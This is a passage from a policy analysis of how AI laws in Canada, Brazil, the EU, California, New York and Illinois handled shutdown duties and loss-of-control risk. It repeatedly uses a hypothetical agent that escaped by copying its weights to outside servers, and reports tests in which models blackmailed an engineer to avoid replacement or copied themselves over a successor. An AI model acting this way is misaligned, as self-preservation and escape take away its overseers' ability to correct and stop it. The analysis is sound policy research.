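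The bill died in January 2025, when then Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, which cancels unfinished government bills. The power in Section 17 therefore counts as proposed and removed, but nobody set out to remove it, so its loss does not support competition or doubt about the risk as an explanation. The privacy bill may also have delayed AIDA, because the committee started with the privacy clauses in 2024 and had not reached the AI ones when the session ended.

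### Brazil: a bill that privacy specialists helped to write

The influence of data protection law is much easier to see in Brazil. A committee of legal experts, appointed by the Senate and led by the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, worked throughout 2022 and presented its text that December, according to The Brazilian Report. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, write that their organization, the research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil, took part in the drafting. They name Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor known for her work on data protection, as the committee's other leader. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the text as Bill 2338/2023. The Senate's published agenda for one hearing on the bill includes a statute of rights, automated decisions, human supervision, and privacy and data protection.

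The version that Brazil's Federal Senate (2024) passed has a chapter of rights. Anyone affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of its decision, challenge the decision and have a human review it. For public bodies, the bill extends explanation and review to decisions that "generate relevant legal effects or that significantly impact the interests of the affected party". This test is very close to the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. FIEMG (2025), an industry federation, also finds the principles of data protection law among the bill's own.

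The Brazilian bill's chapter on rights most likely came from data protection law, given who drafted the bill. It can't have come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, which gave affected people no right to contest a decision. Other parts of the bill do resemble the Act, including its ban on "excessive" risks and its special duties for high-risk systems, and the law firm Campos Thomaz (2023) describes the bill as largely inspired by European legislation.

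The choice of regulator also shows the influence of data protection law. Zanatta and Rielli report that in mid-2024 senators dropped a plan for a single new authority and chose a network of existing regulators, with the data protection authority, ANPD, as coordinator. ANPD would also regulate activities that have no regulator of their own, which would probably include the development of frontier models. In December 2025 the president sent Congress a further bill to create the network and formally give ANPD this role, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

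Little in the Senate's text would help with an escaped agent:

- Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place under real conditions. An escape from a laboratory could therefore fall outside the bill.
- Article 8 requires human supervision of high-risk systems only. A company may use other effective measures if supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.
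- Companies must immediately report an unexpected risk, but the duty concerns risks to the rights of natural persons.
- Article 23 requires users to discontinue a high-risk system if they cannot substantially reduce its risks. It binds only public bodies and companies that run public services.

The bill comes closest to addressing loss of control in Article 15, which lets regulators add to the list of high-risk uses. One criterion they may consider is whether a system is so opaque that people have serious difficulty controlling or supervising it.

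The bill does cover general-purpose AI. Senators added obligations based on "systemic risk", according to DataGuidance, a service that tracks regulation. The term comes from the EU's AI Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that the Act's definition covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Brazilian definition keeps only fundamental rights, "individual and social". A creative lawyer could argue that this still covers health and security, since Brazil's constitution counts both as social rights. But the drafters had the broader definition in front of them and narrowed it to the category that privacy lawyers know best, which is the best single piece of evidence for path dependence in either country.

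Zanatta and Rielli report that in December 2024 senators also removed a duty on developers of generative AI to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks before selling a system. The duty covered risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information, but did not list loss of control. The disputes that Zanatta and Rielli describe were about workers' rights, copyright and online speech. For instance, the National Confederation of Industry persuaded the rapporteur, the senator in charge of the text, to cut protections against mass layoffs. By their account, nobody was asking for a shutdown duty, so no one had to lobby against it.

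The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, but it has since stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The Chamber held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025), but the committee ended the year without a vote (Correio Braziliense, 2025, *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes*). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, then agreed to a plenary vote on 27 May 2026, according to TozziniFreire. The vote did not take place, and in June Motta said that the text was unfinished and needed talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's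 AI Bill and News Copyright*).

Newer Brazilian bills follow the same pattern. In June 2026 a committee of the Chamber approved a bill that would give consumers human review of automated decisions and deletion of their data (TeleSíntese, 2026, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*). In August the same committee approved another bill, which would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use (Gazeta Digital, 2026, *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*). AI agents were in wide use by then, so reliance on a text from 2022 does not fully explain the lawmakers' approach. This looks like the self-reinforcing pattern that Pierson and Mahoney describe.

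The pattern could still change as agencies learn more about AI. ANPD already runs a trial scheme in which three companies test AI products under its supervision, and TozziniFreire notes that one of the products is a platform for the security of autonomous agents. After a year of work on agent security, ANPD may want rules about it.

### Whether the drafting date mattered more

The dates do not support the argument that timing mattered more than the drafts' origins in data protection law. According to that argument, the EU covered frontier models because its text was still open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while other countries had already settled theirs.

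| Text | First official draft | Stage in November 2022 | When general-purpose AI came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | April 2021 | Under negotiation | Council text of May 2022; systemic-risk rules in late 2023 |
| Canada, AIDA | June 2022 | Before the House of Commons | Amendments proposed in November 2023 |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | December 2022 | Experts finishing their draft | During the Senate's work, by December 2024 |

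All three texts were still open to amendment, and in all three countries lawmakers or ministers tried to add general-purpose AI. The EU also began addressing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. The French government, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed provisions on it in May 2022, according to *AI Act updated position* (2022) by the American business lobby AmCham EU. ChatGPT probably had more influence on the later rules on systemic risk. Foundation models, the large models behind such chatbots, were still one of two sticking points on 23 November 2023, when the industry group DIGITALEUROPE published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023).

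Timing helps explain why a bill covers general-purpose models at all, since the original AIDA had no specific rules for them and the amendments came a year after ChatGPT. It explains much less about what the rules cover. Brazil's senators had a year after the EU's political agreement to copy the European language on control, but they adopted the term "systemic risk" without it. However, three texts are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the Canadian and Brazilian drafters were both reading the European one.

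### Strong privacy laws without the gap, and the gap without privacy law

The EU regulated systemic risk despite its strong data protection tradition, but the Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product safety law more than on the GDPR. Product safety law covers goods such as toys and machinery, which is why the Act's remedies include withdrawal and recall. The EU may therefore also be a case of path dependence, but from a different body of law. This argument weakens the explanation, because anyone who can choose each law's origin after the fact can explain every outcome.

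The EU's choice of regulator suggests that a law's subject can determine which agency enforces it, as well as the reverse. In a 2023 note, the Council of the EU kept national market surveillance for ordinary AI systems but reasoned that new rules for general-purpose models would need more centralized oversight, and proposed the AI Office to provide it. The negotiators had a new kind of rule in mind and then looked for a body to enforce it. Brazil's senators, by contrast, gave a new kind of rule to existing agencies.

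California fits the theory less well. It has a general consumer privacy law and a dedicated agency that has written rules on automated decisions, yet it still passed SB 53. Its legislators handled frontier models separately from privacy and required reports about them to go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois named loss of control without having a general consumer privacy law. Existing privacy law therefore does not prevent a state from addressing the risk, though it may where the same few specialists write both privacy and AI laws.

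South Korea and Japan are the reverse case. Both have long-standing data protection laws and commissions to enforce them, but neither put its privacy commission in charge of its AI law. If privacy law were the main reason for leaving out loss of control, their AI laws should have been more likely to include it. Neither names it, so something else must explain the omission in those two countries.

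### A recent example from the UK

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, shows that the rights framing is still strong. The report calls for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its summary concentrates on equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and the right to an effective remedy, and does not mention loss of control. The summary's examples are sexualized deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline and face recognition in public places, all of which involve a person who could complain.

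The committee can't have overlooked the risk. Its chair, Lord Alton, sponsors a bill to ban superintelligence, and in December 2025 he chaired a hearing at which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy testified that AI companies have no way to control what they are building. Asked to rate his worry about superintelligence from one to ten, Yampolskiy said eleven. The other witness, the business professor Ethan Mollick, said four or five, according to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

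Sir Desmond Swayne, an MP on the committee, asked the question in terms of the right to life. Human rights law can therefore cover loss of control more easily than data protection law can, because the right to life applies even when no one has made a decision about a particular person. But the summary prioritizes rights whose violation has already harmed people.

Some people who work on rights also regard frontier rules as a distraction. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, a witness to the same inquiry criticized the AI bill the government was then planning, which officials had described as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

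## What was struck from US state bills, and why

As far as is known, California's legislature has come closer than any other to requiring developers to be able to shut down a frontier model. It passed SB 1047, which included this requirement, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in 2025 without the requirement. Before each bill's hearing, committee staff write an analysis that sets out the proposed amendments and the arguments for and against. These analyses show what happened to the requirement at each stage, and sometimes why.

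### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The developer also had to describe when it would order a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

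SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning, or further training, cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, the main threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence. The duty would therefore have applied to nobody at first.

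Companies that rent out large computing clusters had a similar duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to shut down the machines the customer used to train or run its models.

SB 1047 would have helped the company with the escaped agent mainly before the escape. Once copies were running on other people's servers, the company could argue that it no longer controlled them and that its duty didn't cover them. The duty on cluster operators would rarely have helped either, because running a copy takes far fewer machines than training a model.

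The reporting rule would have worked better. SB 1047 counted the "escape of the model weights" as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General, even if the model had hurt no one.

The fines applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million and $30 million. If a developer had failed to build a shutdown mechanism but caused no harm or imminent threat, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

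### How the duty changed before the vote

The shutdown duty was narrower at first. Under the March 2024 version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes it, a developer needed a "kill switch" only if it could not make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to certify before training that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of the model and its weights, in response to harm or an imminent threat.

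The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the exemption, by then renamed, required developers to certify a model's safety before training it, when they couldn't yet tell what it would be capable of. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption in June 2024, which extended the shutdown duty to every developer of a covered model.

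The same amendments narrowed the duty in another way. The previous definition of a full shutdown covered all copies of a model on any computer held by the developer or a cluster operator, with a confusingly worded exception for some licensed models. The new definition excluded modified versions that the developer didn't control. The committee also wanted to let developers build the shutdown into the hardware that runs a model, rather than into the model itself.

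Between June and the final vote in late August, the legislature removed the explicit references to court-ordered shutdown and deletion. The final text allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief", under which a judge might have ordered either. The legislature also dropped a proposed oversight agency, the Frontier Model Division, and relaxed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

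The legislature itself weakened the state's power to have a model stopped, but the requirement that developers be able to stop a model stayed in the bill until the governor vetoed it.

### Industry's objections and the replies

In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 organizations against SB 1047 and two more that would oppose it unless it changed. None was a frontier developer. Most were business associations, such as the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, and some had no obvious stake in AI, such as the Flasher Barricade Association. The 39 supporters included AI safety groups, start-ups and the state council of a large service workers' union. Later that summer OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got several of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

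The most direct objection to the shutdown duty came from people who work with open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot switch it off. The Chamber of Commerce argued that a shutdown duty would discourage developers from publishing weights. The committee replied that the duty covered only models that developers controlled, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". This answers the technical objection, but it also means the duty would have ended once a developer released a model's weights, which is when it becomes impossible to stop the model.

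The Chamber argued that liability should lie with the user who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi explains that the bill kept the original developer responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million.

The committee's staff doubted whether a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others might change so much. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). According to leaked figures, which the staff warned might be unreliable, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone else could therefore alter a published model for very little money, and its developer would still be responsible for the result.

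The final bill partly met this objection. It required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and it covered only harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. The committee also argued that developers already claimed to carry out these risk assessments. These are good answers for a model that stays on its developer's servers, since the developer can watch how people use it and cut them off, but they are less convincing for open-weight models.

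The Chamber of Commerce also called the requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The example it gave in detail was the duty to certify a model's safety before training it, which the committee then removed. The Chamber did not argue that a company would be unable to switch off a model on its own servers. Doing this promptly is still harder than it sounds for a company that has thousands of copies running in its own research, or customers in hospitals and power grids. But this is an engineering problem, and the bill left developers to decide how to solve it.

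By the summer of 2024, liability and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk were more contentious than the shutdown duty. The Chamber acknowledged that the latest amendments took "important steps" towards addressing the open-source community's concerns. The shutdown duty may have failed because it was in the same bill as the more contentious provisions, since a California governor cannot veto one clause of a bill like this and sign the rest.

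### The veto

Newsom did not dispute the risk in his message of 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, reprints much of the message.

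Newsom's veto message mostly criticized the bill's method. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and for lacking an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He warned more briefly that the bill might curtail innovation. None of these objections was specifically about the shutdown duty.

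The strictness of SB 1047's duties probably mattered more to Newsom than its choice of threshold, although his veto message criticized the bill's focus on large models. A year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large developers above the same computing threshold, so that criticism was at least as good a reason to reject SB 53. The bills differ most in what they demand. SB 1047 would have required safeguards and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they do.

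Two arguments in Newsom's veto message also match those of the trade associations. The Chamber of Commerce had complained that SB 1047 regulated the technology rather than its high-risk uses. The Chamber and two allies later wrote that they had also warned about powerful models from small developers during the debate on the bill. These matches are consistent with industry having persuaded Newsom, but both arguments were common in 2024 and he could have reached them without lobbying.

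Later events are more consistent with Newsom's demand for better evidence. He commissioned an expert report soon after the veto, and in November 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, his administration recommended both a shutdown duty and a state power to order a shutdown. This suggests that his objection to shutdown duties was not fixed. He may have wanted more proof, or he may have found such duties too risky politically until an incident made them easier to defend.

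### The expert report and the return as SB 53

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The group published the final version in June 2025. The report grouped loss of control with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as risks for which the evidence was unclear but growing.

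The group's recommendations were mostly about information. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group wanted developers to be open about their risks and safety practices, report incidents, let outsiders evaluate their models, and protect whistleblowers. The report drew on the examples of tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer, and energy companies, whose internal simulations had predicted harms from their products. The missing safeguard in both cases was disclosure, whereas an analogy with nuclear power or aviation might have led the group towards shutdown systems.

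Until then SB 53 had been a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0. Wiener rewrote it in July to follow the report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the report may have given him the go-ahead. The phrase "loss of control" appeared in the new findings and in the list of reportable incidents. The findings repeat the report's three examples, so the phrase most likely came into California law from a group the governor had appointed after vetoing the shutdown duty.

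Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, so the change between them is unusually good evidence of why the shutdown duty was dropped. He knew about the risk and had workable wording for the duty, which both houses had passed less than a year before. The veto of SB 1047 explains the omission more easily than doubt or a lack of expertise does.

The Assembly committee then made SB 53 stricter. On 16 July it approved the bill 9 to 0 and added annual outside audits over the technology industry's objections, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports. Critics had said there were too few qualified auditors, so the committee delayed the audits until 2030 to give the auditing market time to grow.

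It also added a much weaker version of the shutdown duty, which would have required a developer to publish whether it could promptly shut down the copies of its models that it owned and controlled. According to the committee's analysis, a developer without this ability would only have had to say so. Even that would have been useful, because customers, insurers and legislators would have learned which companies had a way to stop their models.

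This was the privacy committee, which had also extended the shutdown duty in SB 1047. A background in privacy law did not make legislators overlook loss of control here. The committee's staff described tests in which one model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced and another copied itself over its successor, but noted that experts disagreed about how much such results mean.

### The cuts of September 2025

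The legislature amended SB 53 again on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, describes the changes made by then. Several cuts concerned loss of control.

| Subject | Committee's text, July 2025 | Text of 5 September 2025 |
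|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer publishes whether it can shut down the copies it controls | No provision |
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their removal | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property loss | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Reportable unless a test was designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
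| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The July text would almost certainly have required the company with the escaped agent to report the escape, because the agent had taken its own weights to outside servers. The text that became law may not require that report. The July text also counted evading the developer's control as a dangerous capability (fifth row), so a company would have had to tell the state when a model first became able to escape, by the company's own measure, even if the model had not yet done so.

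The committee says the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It lists the main changes, which include removing the audits, lowering the penalties and limiting reportable incidents to those that cause harm. This is close to conclusive evidence of industry influence, because it is an official statement, made at the time, of why the legislature cut specific provisions on loss of control.

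The cuts to these bills are weaker evidence for the competition explanation as a whole. Opponents may have feared that developers would leave California or fall behind rivals elsewhere, and the Chamber of Commerce had said of SB 1047 that it made AI business "too risky in California". But they also had objections that would apply even without competition. In a joint letter, the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that hackers might steal the risk summaries from the state, that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that $1 million was too much for a paperwork error. The groups did not dispute in the letter that powerful models could cause a catastrophe, and they complained that the bill left out dangerous models from small developers.

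The committee's list of cuts does not mention the shutdown disclosure, though one item, "simplifying disclosure requirements", might include it. A developer could have complied by adding about a sentence to its website, so expense is an unlikely reason for removing it. A developer might have disliked it because admitting that it had no way to shut a model down would look bad in court after an accident, or because a published list of such admissions would strengthen the case for a mandate. Alternatively, someone may have cut the clause while shortening the text, without anyone objecting.

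By September, five organizations still opposed the bill outright and four more opposed it unless it was amended, although the committee cautioned that some might not have caught up with the latest amendments. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had moved into the second group. Anthropic now supported the bill and contrasted its disclosure rules with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". We can't tell from these lists how hard each group pressed for a given cut, because they leave out the money and private meetings behind each position.

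Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did, and that without a law, companies might cut back on safety to compete. This suggests that voluntary commitments may have influenced which duties could pass in SB 53, though they did not replace the law, contrary to what the voluntary explanation would predict. Publishing a safety framework was already normal among the leading companies, so a duty to publish one met much less resistance than a duty to build something new.

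### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, nine months after the veto of SB 1047. The act kept parts of SB 1047, but its text never contained a shutdown duty. It banned developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required them to report incidents including the escape of model weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request. It did not use the phrase "loss of control".

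Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. The amendment replaced most of the text with language from California's law, removing the ban on risky deployment and adding the term "loss of control". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June text set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law allows a tenth of those amounts. The committee also listed independent audits among the June text's requirements in its July 2025 analysis, but not in its September analysis. The final law does not require them.

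Illinois brought back the audit requirement, and its audits start two years before California's would have. This difference fits the competition explanation fairly well, because Illinois has no frontier developers to lose and California has most of them. But Illinois also acted later, when more firms could do such audits, and it did not add a shutdown duty.

| Bill | Shutdown provision | How it treats loss of control |
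|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024 | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Does not use the phrase, but makes the escape of weights and some autonomous behaviour reportable |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | None | Similar to SB 1047 |
| SB 53, committee's text of July 2025 | Developer must disclose whether it can shut models down | Names it; reportable if it causes injury or property loss |
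| SB 53, signed September 2025 | None | Names it; reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | None | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | None | Same as SB 53 |

Shutdown duties disappeared from these bills just as the bills began to name loss of control as a risk, first in SB 53 and then in the final amendment to the RAISE Act. SB 1047 never used the phrase, but it would have made more escapes reportable than any of the laws that do, so the new wording doesn't show growing attention to the problem. Legislators found it easier to agree on naming the risk than on duties to address it, probably because naming it requires nothing of developers.

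### Provisions that nobody drafted

California's records explain deletions much better than New York's. Hochul and the legislative leaders negotiated the RAISE amendments in private, and no public analysis explains each change as the Assembly committee's analysis does for SB 53. The close match with California's law suggests that one aim was a common standard. Developers wanted one, and it also made the law easier to defend while the federal government was threatening to override state AI laws.

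Amendment histories cannot explain why a provision was never in a bill. SB 1047 did not require developers to rehearse a shutdown, although an untested mechanism may fail when needed. It also did not require them to be able to find copies of a model that had left their servers. The later state laws do not let an official order a company to halt a training run. Drafters may never have thought of these provisions, or may have considered them and expected them to fail.

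The veto makes it harder to judge why later bills lacked a shutdown duty. After September 2024, anyone writing a frontier AI bill in New York or Illinois knew that California's legislature had passed such a duty and its governor had vetoed the bill. Leaving the duty out was a sensible way to get a bill signed. The records therefore show only that a shutdown duty was never proposed in the RAISE Act, which looks like doubt or ignorance, even though the real reason may have been California's veto.

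## Timing: competition and the turn against regulation after 2024

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the federal government was moving toward regulating AI. Eighteen days earlier, the Department of Commerce had proposed that developers of the most powerful models report to it every quarter, including on whether their models could copy themselves. Four months after the veto, a new president revoked the order behind the proposal. This is the pattern to expect if competition explains the gap in AI law, because governments would then plan provisions before the turn against regulation and drop them after it, most sharply where rivalry is strongest.

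### The federal duty that existed before 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. The order covers "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). It gives three examples: making weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

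The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Developers had to report their training plans, their security measures for model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the three US states and South Korea later adopted.

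This was a process duty that also named the risk, almost two years before SB 53. The company with the escaped agent would have had to tell the government about any test in which the agent had copied itself, but it would not have had to run such a test or be able to stop the agent.

The department first collected the information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. In its proposal for a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024), it estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

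The department defended the rule partly by arguing that the US defence industry had to build these models into its products to keep up with foreign rivals, so the government needed to know which models were safe and reliable. Competition can therefore lead officials to favour more reporting by developers, and it leads to fewer rules only if a government believes that rules would make it fall behind.

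### From revocation to preemption

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he issued a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which called earlier policies barriers to innovation and made "global AI dominance" the goal. It directed officials to identify agency actions taken under Biden's order that hindered that goal, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The new order does not mention loss of control.

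| Date | Event | Content on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Names evasion of human control; developers report test results |
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce Department proposes quarterly reports | Same definition, same tests |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | Ends the order's reporting duty |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate strikes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | None |
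| 23 July 2025 | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Research on control, but no duties |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Names the risk; process duty |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | None |
| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Process duty; names the risk once amended |
| 20 March 2026 | White House sends Congress its recommendations | None |
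| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Names the risk; process duty with an audit |

With its own reporting duty gone, the administration turned to the states. Federal law can override state law, which is known as preemption, and in the spring of 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use this power to block nearly all state AI regulation for ten years. They later revised the proposal so that only states that did not regulate AI would get certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that a majority of Republican governors had opposed it.

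The vote is weak evidence of support for frontier AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to strike the ban, spoke about children and about performers whose voices and faces AI can imitate. A failed compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on those two subjects, but not laws on catastrophic risk. The vote still mattered for loss of control, because Wiener rewrote SB 53 the same month, and under the ban California might have had to give up federal subsidies to enact it.

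The AI Action Plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) came out three weeks after the vote. It says Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is an objection more to what the reports might lead to than to the reports themselves. The plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award money, but accepts that states may pass "prudent laws". It also recommends a research programme on controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on a model whose behaviour they can't predict. The administration therefore saw control as a problem worth funding research to solve, at least for its own uses.

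The December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), was more confrontational. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to list the most burdensome of those laws. States with laws on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money.

Two clauses on disclosure threatened the state frontier laws most directly, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois rely almost entirely on disclosure and reporting. One required the list to include laws that might force developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution. The other directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order;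 that takes action by a court, Congress or an agency with the necessary legal power.

Trump also asked for draft legislation. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also advises Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. On frontier risks, it recommends only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most capable models and plan for any concerns. If Congress adopted these recommendations as written, it would probably override the state laws that name loss of control, and no federal duty would replace them.

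Congress has not preempted state AI laws. When the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appeared, Congress had passed no law giving the government broad powers over AI, and the bills of 2026 have not changed that. For now, preemption threatens existing provisions, but it explains missing ones only where it has discouraged a state from trying to pass them.

The administration's dislike of rules also has limits. Its June 2026 scheme for testing frontier models before release is voluntary, but CSIS reports that in the same month it used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model was linked to that model's advanced cyber capabilities. The government is therefore willing in principle to restrict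 a leading American company's models, even in the middle of a race, but it acted here over hacking and foreign access, using a power it already had.

### Race, patchwork and company pressure

American officials tend to object to AI regulation on grounds of both innovation and international competition. In Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, complained that 50 state regimes could stifle innovation and cost America its lead in the AI race. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, which supports the framework, also links Trump's call for one federal standard to an "AI Cold War" against China. Critics of the moratorium on state AI laws suspected another motive and called it a gift to companies that wanted to avoid accountability.

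A different change would satisfy each of these objections. Someone who fears falling behind rival countries should accept a duty if those countries impose it too. Someone who objects to state laws that differ should accept even a strict duty if it is the same in every state. A company that objects to the cost wants a lighter duty, whoever imposes it and however uniform it is.

The objection that state laws create a patchwork of rules is weak against frontier AI laws. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are already very similar. In his December order, Trump expresses particular concern for start-ups, but these laws mostly bind large companies. The order's main example of a bad state law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has nothing to do with loss of control. If differences between states were the only problem, the White House could have recommended California's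 SB 53 for the entire country, with little extra burden on developers that already comply with it.

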